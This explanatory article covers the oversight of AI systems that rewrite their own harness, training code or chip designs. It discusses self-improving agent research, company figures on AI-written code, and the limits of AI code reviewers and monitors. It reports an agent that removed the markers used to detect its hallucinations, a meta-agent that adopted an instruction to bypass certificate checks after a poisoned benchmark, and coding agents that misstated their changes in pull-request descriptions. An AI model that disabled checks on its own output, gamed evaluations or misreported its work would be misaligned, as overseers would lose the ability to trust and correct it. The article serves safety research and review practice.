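# Oversight of AI systems that design or modify their own hardware or code

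## What does it mean for an AI system to modify itself?

Self-modification is a change to an AI system's code, weights, training process or hardware that the system itself proposed or drafted. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a neural network behaves. A harness, the ordinary program code around the network, gives it tools, memory and instructions. Engineers have always altered these parts by hand, but AI systems increasingly write the changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own count, and it covers the whole codebase, including parts that neither run nor train Claude.

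Someone has to establish that each such change is safe, and ordinary software review can only partly do this. People trust a system because of tests they ran on it. Once the system changes, those results apply to the old version, and the system being tested may have made the change itself.

A change counts as self-modification only if it lasts. A reminder given to a model in the middle of a task changes its behavior only until the task ends. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses the term "self-improvement" only for durable changes to the model's weights or to the surrounding prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

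### The layers, from easiest to hardest to undo

The shallowest layer of itself that an AI system can modify is its stored instructions and memory. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent identifies the problem, writes itself a standing instruction to run the tests first, tries the instruction on tasks it has not seen, and keeps it. A person can undo this change by deleting the sentence the agent added.

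The next layer a system can modify is its harness code. In Hyperagents, a research system that Pu and colleagues discuss, a "meta-agent" rewrites the program of a second agent that does the tasks, and can also rewrite its own improvement procedure. Restoring the earlier program is routine, but it doesn't undo what the altered agent did in the meantime. Ren and colleagues rate changes at these outer layers as faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, but warn that they can still alter behaviour substantially.

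A system changes its weights when, for example, it attempts a batch of problems, a grader marks the attempts, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Such updates are slow and expensive, and they affect everything the model does. An operator who kept the old weights can reload them, but doing so removes the update's improvements along with its faults.

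Changing the training process is a deeper kind of self-modification, because it affects every later model. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that these multiples do not carry over to real training runs. If a rewrite of this kind introduced a subtle fault into a real run, restoring the old code would not fix the models already trained with the new code.

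*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes a system that buys more memory of the same type, which has only grown, from one that engineers a faster type of memory, which has improved its own design. Hardware changes are the hardest to reverse. An engineer can discard a design while it is still a file, but after fabrication the part has to be replaced or worked around in software.

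This ordering reflects how hard a change is to undo once somebody has noticed the problem. It is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, as a later example of a single bad instruction shows.

### Editing itself, designing a successor, helping the engineers

People use "self-improving AI" to describe three activities that call for different kinds of oversight. A running system may edit itself, as when an agent rewrites its own harness between tasks. A system may instead design a separate successor, which people can examine before it replaces anything. Or it may help human engineers with either job, in which case people still choose the goal and decide what to adopt.

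The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) distinguished self-editing from succession in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. An overseer has reason to prefer succession, because it leaves an incumbent (the version now running) and a candidate (the changed version that might replace it) side by side, with a natural moment to compare them and reject the candidate. A system that edits itself in service can put a change into effect before anyone reviews it.

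Today, AI systems usually help engineers improve AI rather than doing it alone. Yampolskiy would not call it self-improvement when human scientists build better AI with ever better software tools, because the scientists themselves don't change. He reserves "direct" recursive self-improvement for a system responsible for all its own modifications. That distinction matters less for safety than it seems to. If Claude drafts a change to Claude's training code and an engineer approves it after a glance, the change is a self-modification in every way that matters to a reviewer.

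Training a model on its own output blurs the boundary further. Ren and colleagues distinguish systems that directly edit their own prompts or tools from systems whose behaviour generates the data on which an outside procedure then trains them. The second kind of system never edits its own weights, but it produces much of the data that shapes them.

### From Good to "recursive self-improvement"

In the 1962 essay, Good proposed to teach a machine its own construction and then ask it for a larger and more economical design. He guessed this would happen in 1978. The famous version of his argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence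 explosion" would follow. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the passage to its end, where Good calls such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Both Yampolskiy and Ren et al. quote the line but omit the proviso, which is the part that bears on oversight.

The term "seed AI" came into use around 2000 for an AI that starts modestly and improves its own architecture. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), uses it alongside "recursive self-enhancement". The modern phrase, "recursive self-improvement", appeared soon after. The Foresight Institute's announcement of another Yudkowsky paper, which he later dated to 2002, mentioned a discussion of "recursive self-improvement and seed AI".

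Doubts about an intelligence explosion arose alongside the terms used to describe it. J. Storrs Hall pointed out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to improve itself without limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own source code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. He counted a system as recursively self-improving only if it got better at improving itself, and in 2015 he knew of no working example.

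By 2026 the phrase was widely used and its meaning had loosened. An Anthropic essay applies it to a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Scientific American, reporting on the essay, described the system as needing "little human input" rather than none. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark on future versions of Claude built "without human involvement". OpenAI had used the term in a December 2025 post, which said the process could be dangerous if researchers do not share what they learn about it.

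Pu and colleagues give a stricter definition, which turns on what changes:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1})$$

$$(B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

Here $h$ is how the system currently does its tasks, $E$ is new experience, $\mathcal{A}$ is the learning process, and $B$ stands for the choices that govern that process, such as which examples to train on. The first line describes ordinary learning. In the second, a procedure $U$ uses feedback $F$ to revise both the learning choices and itself. For the agent with the untested patches, an instruction to run tests changes $h$. A new rule that favours corrected mistakes when selecting training examples changes $B$. If the agent replaces its way of finding such rules, for example by searching over several candidates instead of making one adjustment, it changes $U$. Pu and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement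 only when later cycles reuse the new $U$.

The same system can qualify under one usage and not the other. Pu and colleagues allow human approval, which Anthropic's "fully autonomously" appears to exclude. A model that designed its successor alone by a fixed method would satisfy Anthropic's wording but fail Pu and colleagues' stricter test. Overseers need not wait for this dispute to be settled, because a faulty change is harmful whichever definition applies.

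### The stages of a change, and who may judge it

However deep it goes, a change passes through roughly the same steps.

| Stage | What happens | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Identify a weakness and ask for a change | The system, users, engineers |
| Draft | Write the new instruction, code, training recipe or circuit | The system or engineers |
| Review | Read the draft against the specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do | A person or tool with no part in the drafting |
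| Test | Run the candidate against the incumbent | People who control tests that the drafter cannot alter |
| Approve | Accept or refuse, and answer for the decision | A named person at the modifying party, the person or firm that decides to adopt the change |
| Install | Put exactly the approved version into service | An operator or tool with no power to edit it |
| Monitor | Watch for failures and, if need be, order a rollback to the earlier version | People and tools outside the changed system's control |

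Pu and colleagues divide the cycle into diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. The evaluation step combines review, testing and approval, and in their basic account the system performs it. This fairly describes how many research prototypes run, but it leaves a major safety gap, because the central rule of oversight is that whoever drafts a change should not also judge it.

The rule applies even if no one suspects the drafter of bad faith, because a drafter that has misread a requirement will tend to write a test with the same misreading, and the draft will pass. Search makes this worse, since a system that generates many drafts and keeps the top scorer will favour any draft that exploits a flaw in the scoring, whether or not any part of the system aims to deceive. Pu and colleagues cite work in which acceptance scores rose while externally measured correctness fell. They add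 that when a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may only reflect a change in those criteria.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, also depended on an outside judge. It stored its own problem-solving rules as data that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 critique, report that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed the useless rules by hand.

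Separating the author of code from its reviewer takes time, which is the serious argument against it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much code. In response, the company uses an automated Claude reviewer to read every proposed change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Even an automated second reader is therefore worth having. It is less clear whether Claude can judge its own drafts, since a fresh copy of the model has no stake in the draft but has the same weights and presumably some of the same blind spots.

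Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it measured whether its models choose better next steps in research than people do. It took 129 moments where a researcher had gone astray and had a separate Claude judge the model's suggestion against the human's choice. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the comparison on 127 moments where the human's choice had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge doesn't automatically favor Claude models, but it doesn't rule out a weaker bias toward them.

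The drafter can still help with the review. Its explanation and tests are often the reviewer's best starting point, as long as the reviewer treats them as claims to verify. In one theoretical design, the Gödel machine, a mathematical proof would replace the judge.

### When a modification is major

A major modification is one after which reviewers can no longer assume that the earlier evidence of safety still holds, regardless of how many lines of code changed. To decide whether a change is major, a reviewer lists what the last approval was based on and asks which items the change could affect.

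Suppose an edit disables the line in a harness that checks whether the user has permission to delete a file before the agent deletes it. If the test suite only includes permitted deletions, the edited and original versions will score the same. The modification is still major, because every earlier finding that the agent could not delete other people's files depended on that line.

Something close to this happened in an experiment recounted by Pu and colleagues. Roesner and Kohno gave Hyperagents a poisoned benchmark containing tasks with self-signed certificates, which are digital credentials that a server issues to itself without an outside authority vouching for it. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to bypass certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks from outside the benchmark, and they continued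 to do so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The fault was in the layer that is easiest to undo, so removing it required no retraining, though someone had to find it first.

Conversely, a system might rewrite its whole harness, a hundred thousand lines, without changing how it behaves. All the evidence about its behaviour would then carry over, and the modification would not be major on that account. Tests can't fully establish that the behaviour is identical because they sample only some inputs, whereas equivalence checking proves that two programs give the same outputs for every allowed input. A cautious reviewer should treat the rewrite as major until someone other than the drafter has supplied such a proof or something close to it.

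Even when a rewrite is proven equivalent to the original code, a person who understood the original may not understand the rewrite. Yampolskiy describes rewrites that keep the algorithm and change only how the code looks to a person trying to understand it, a technique that virus writers use to evade detection. (Confusingly, he uses the term "self-modification" only for these rewrites.) If the last approval relied partly on an engineer having read and understood the harness, that part of the approval has lapsed, and someone must read the new code.

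A system could also alter only the procedure by which it accepts its next update, without changing any of its current outputs. Pu and colleagues hold that such a revision calls for re-examining the evaluations and safeguards that govern later updates. It also counts as major, because the earlier approval was based on the old procedure for vetting the next change.

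## Which parts of themselves do AI systems already change?

AI systems already rewrite their own harness code and speed up the code that trains their successors, and one of them has redesigned a circuit in a Google AI chip. Harness code is the best documented of the three, because researchers have published the programs and records of each edit. Most public information about the changes to training code and chips comes from the companies themselves.

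### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that rewrites its own harness to get better at coding. It is named after the theoretical Gödel machine, which would adopt a change only after proving that it helps. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so their program tests each change on a benchmark instead.

A run starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model's weights don't change, but the agent can rewrite its own Python code, including its tools and the way it calls the model. The program keeps every working agent in an archive, which at first holds only this one.

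Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, with odds that favor agents that score well and have few working offspring. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a very similar rule in the successor system:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is an agent's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and $n_i$ is the number of working offspring the agent already has. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to $w_i$. Suppose the top three agents score 50%, 45% and 40%, so $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 45%. If the best agent already has four offspring, its weight is about 0.12. If the third has none, its weight is about 0.38, and the program is about three times as likely to select it as the best agent. The program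 therefore often selects agents that are not currently the best.

Next, a model reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent attempted, then proposes one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent. The prompt for the proposal also contains the benchmark's private tests for that task, so the tests can influence the next rewrite even though the agent can't see them while it works on the task.

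The new agent then attempts tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. It starts with 10 tasks, to show that it can still edit code, and then attempts 50 more. It goes on to another 140 only if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.

A new agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

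After 80 iterations, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The underlying model was the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the whole gain came from the harness. Later agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single string instead of rewriting the file, and make several attempts at a task before a model picked the best one. Newer models have since saturated the benchmark, so 50% is no longer a notable score.

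The 50% score probably overstates the system's ability somewhat, since it is the best of many noisy scores. Zhang and colleagues also think it likely that the models were trained on SWE-bench tasks. The transfer tests are better evidence. When the researchers swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, a different coding benchmark, the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original. Self-editing also mattered, because gains tapered off early in a comparison run where the original agent did all the editing.

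The researchers wrote the admission rule, and the program applied it without anyone approving individual edits. They ran every agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with strict time limits, monitored the code changes, and did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. They report no sign of harmful or malicious behavior, although one agent in a side experiment removed the markers they were using to detect hallucination.

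### What Hyperagents made editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the step that decides what to improve next. The researchers had written that step by hand for coding tasks. This limit was tolerable while the benchmark also tested coding, because an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at fixing itself. But *Hyperagents* points out that getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at fixing itself.

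Hyperagents removes the limit by putting its meta-agent in the same program as the task agent, which does the tasks, and letting the meta-agent edit the whole program. The meta-agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It can read earlier versions and their scores.

| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and workflow for the task | Editable | Editable |
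| Step that decides what to change next | Fixed | Editable |
| Rule for choosing a parent | Fixed | Fixed, except in a preliminary experiment |
| Benchmark tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Underlying model | Frozen | Frozen |

With this freedom, the meta-agents wrote themselves tools that nobody had asked for, including a tracker that compares average scores across generations and a memory file of conclusions and plans. In one run, where the task was to predict whether a conference would accept a paper, the meta-agent wrote in its memory file that generation 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. In a later entry, it wrote that generation 66 was accepting 94% of papers because generation 65's changes had overcorrected, and in a third it described the fix.

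Zhang and colleagues tested whether such tools make agents better at improving by moving agents from runs on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta-agent, the part that rewrites code, and gave it 50 iterations to produce a better task agent. The original meta-agent had a median gain of zero, while the transferred agents gained 0.630 in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost all of this benefit came from the meta-agent, since transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent.

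The initial agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so part of any gain comes from learning that format. Hyperagents clearly beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on paper review and robotics, but its lead over a version of that system that people had customized for those tasks was not statistically significant. After 200 further iterations on the grading task, the transferred agents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for agents starting from scratch, but this difference was not significant either. Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

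No one approved individual edits here either. The agents ran in containers without general network access, and the researchers logged every prompt, tool call and code change. They also kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach, partly so the agents couldn't game it. This does not protect against a bad benchmark, which is how the instruction to bypass certificate checks got into this same system in Roesner and Kohno's experiment.

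The researchers chose to keep the remaining limits. In the preliminary experiment, they let the system edit its own rule for choosing parents. They say future versions might modify the evaluation procedure, the execution environment and eventually the hardware. They also warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them.

### AlphaEvolve, training code and chips

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, uses a similar kind of search on other people's code. The Gemini models write candidate programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and a database of the results supplies material for the next prompts. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.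 Since Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, this is a small case of a system changing the process that produces its successors.

AlphaEvolve proposed a hardware change to Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for AI work. It rewrote an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication to remove unneeded bits, although engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily. Google integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU, on condition that it pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. AlphaEvolve wrote the proposal in Verilog, the standard language of chip designers, so engineers could read it as they would a colleague's.

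A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent "a regular tool" for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said the agent proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. The agent also took two days to find better policies for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), which had previously taken people months.

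The posts show that a machine-drafted change went into a production chip design after a separate verification step, but neither gives the circuit's savings in power or chip area or identifies who approved it. If Dean means the circuit from the 2025 post, his remark is also a warning for reviewers, because a counterintuitive design will be harder to judge by reading.

### How much of model development do AI systems do?

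John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of AI models to write code for the next (*What is recursive self-improvement?*, Fortune, 2026). In 2026, companies reported handing more of this work to AI.

In February 2026, OpenAI said its researchers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to improve training and support the deployment of later versions. It said they also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for that release, and that the model proposed fixes. By this account, the model was helping human researchers who ran the project. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes the passage in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*.

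Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merges into production. It calls this count conservative because its attribution has gaps and some of the remaining lines were generated automatically, not written by people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Engineers direct and review this work. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

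Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on September 17, 2026, in an attempt to measure who did the thinking, which a count of lines of code doesn't show. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

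By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still gave the August figure. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and acknowledged in its September post that its own models made the ratings.

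That same month, OpenAI announced that it had developed an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

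The companies report all of these figures themselves and choose what to count. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. That could eventually make the index more reliable.

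METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of Anthropic staff about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In a separate poll that March, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

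Having AI do a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make the work much faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document for a model it launched in September 2026, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. This is compatible with the index. If AI makes a quarter of a project four times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project finishes only about 1.2 times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review is one of the parts that have not kept pace.

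The lack of acceleration is somewhat reassuring about an intelligence explosion but much less so about oversight, because reviewers must handle however many changes AI drafts, whether or not those changes speed up the next model. METR made a related criticism of the February report, saying it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

### Does any system complete the loop without human approval?

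Inside a sandbox, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents propose, draft, test and adopt changes to themselves for dozens of iterations with no person approving any of them. But the loop is limited. People chose the benchmark and the underlying model, and the adopted agents served only as starting points for further experiments.

No published account describes a complete loop for a system in real use. AL5 on Epoch's scale requires an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement. Anthropic says none of the work it measured meets that standard. The closest example it has published is a research project from April 2026, in which Claude agents studied how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance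 and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

However, people can approve a finished change while seeing very little of how the system arrived at it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. Of the roughly one billion actions Anthropic analyzed for that month, it blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

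## How is a proposed code change reviewed?

A review begins with a file of evidence about the change, and a good file contains six documents. Suppose an agent proposes to speed up its own harness, which currently checks a user's permission before every file deletion. The new version would check once, at the start of a session, and reuse the result.

| Document | In this example | What it can reveal |
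|---|---|---|
| Exact difference from the incumbent | Forty changed lines and one updated library | Changes that the description leaves out |
| Stated purpose | Fewer permission checks, so faster deletions | Edits that do nothing for the purpose |
| Assumptions | Permissions stay the same during a session | Conditions that may be false in real use |
| Hazard analysis | An administrator withdraws a user's access, and the agent goes on deleting files for that user | Harms that nobody has tested for |
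| Test evidence | Same benchmark score, shorter running time | Whether anyone tried the hazardous case |
| Rollback plan | Restore the old harness and recover files from backup | Damage that the old code cannot undo |

The reviewer should independently compare the proposed version with the one actually in service, checking libraries, settings and stored instructions as well as program code. The fault in Roesner and Kohno's experiment was a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks, which a reviewer looking only for changes in program logic could easily miss.

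Tests start from inputs somebody thought of, while a hazard analysis starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. In the example, the benchmark shows no problem, and only the hazard analysis reveals the missing test. The rollback plan should also name the person who can order a rollback and the warning sign that would prompt it. The whole file for a spelling correction in an error message might be three lines long.

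### The drafter's explanation

An AI system that drafts a code change usually also writes the description of it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposals to merge a set of code changes) from five AI coding agents. An automated score marked 1.7% of the descriptions as clearly inconsistent with the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are rough because, compared with human judgments, the score missed almost half of the mismatches, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

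They also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them the agent claimed a change it had not made, and in 22.0% it understated the scope of what it had done. A reviewer can catch the first kind of error by looking for the claimed change. Understatement is more dangerous because a reviewer who is short of time reads the parts of the code that the description mentions. Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. They probably noticed many of the problems, but they still merged 115 of the clearly mismatched pull requests.

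It is therefore safer to read the difference first and then check each sentence of the explanation against it. A reviewer can measure whether the candidate makes fewer permission checks, but the claim of "no effect on security" needs an argument, and in this example the argument fails.

### Reading capacity

Careful review takes time, and AI systems now draft changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The median pull request had also grown, from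 35 changed lines to 61.

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

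Despite this, the usual signs of quality barely changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have reverted more changes if thinner review had let through many that immediately broke the product. But it does not show that reviewers were catching as many faults as before. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and prefer reverting it to writing a fix. The fault in the example's permission change could go unnoticed for months, until an administrator withdrew someone's access during a session. Faults in the latest changes also had little time to surface before the data ended.

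The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays steady. If the volume of changes triples and the revert rate doesn't change, engineers have to undo three times as many changes that they had approved. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because more lenient reviewers also merge more changes.

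This was one company with an explicit target and no spending limit on AI tools, and the public record elsewhere looks less dramatic. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it. Projects that skipped reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. That may be sensible for ordinary software, but it is risky for a system that modifies itself, because those tests will be used to help judge its next change.

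*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. A formal review can be an approval without comments, and human comments per thousand lines of code fell.

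### How much do AI reviewers catch?

AI reviewers took over much of the reading at the company He and colleagues studied. Outside researchers have measured detection rates similar to or below the one in three that Anthropic estimated for its own AI reviewer. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight frontier models the changed lines from 350 pull requests, and they found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had flagged. All eight did worse when they also received the surrounding code.

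Human reviewers miss bugs too, so matching their comments is an imperfect standard. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) instead took 174 bugs that developers had later fixed and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. They then asked AI reviewers to review those pull requests. The best systems found about 33% of the bugs, and just under half of the most severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a team could easily be pleased with such a tool while it missed most bugs of this kind. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.2, is well behind the best current models.

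Newer models do better but still accept many wrong patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches written by AI agents for Django, a widely used web framework. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at either setting.

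Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong before review, high-effort review raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. This roughly halves the proportion of bad patches for about 12 cents a review. The review is good value as a filter but a poor basis for approving a major modification. The 45% figure may make the model look worse than it is, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses AI review as a gate.

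### Why a second reviewer may add little

If one reviewer accepts 45% of faulty changes, adding a second who is just as good ought to reduce this to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. That calculation assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's. If each reviewer misses a share $m$ of faulty changes and their misses have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

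A correlation of 0 means the misses are unrelated, and 1 means both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two answers was better. At that correlation, the first reviewer would miss 45 of 100 faulty changes and the second would stop 11 of those, so 34 would get past both. If the misses were unrelated, the second would stop 25. The correlation for code review may well be different, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

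For larger panels, Hossain and colleagues convert the average correlation $\bar\rho$ into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The main panel of ten smaller open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had an average error correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same company, so using another company's model for the second review doesn't guarantee independence. Adding the open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the independent information. But the three frontier models alone had a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel, so a reviewer's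 skill matters as well as its independence.

Models' mistakes seem to overlap more as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI oversight while the models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

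A model that reviews the same code repeatedly can miss the same faults each time. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra review 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. One review caught 10.7% of them on average, and eight reviews together caught 30.0%. Eight independent reviews, each with a 10.7% chance of catching any given faulty program, would have caught about 60%. The eight reviews also flagged 16.0% of correct programs.

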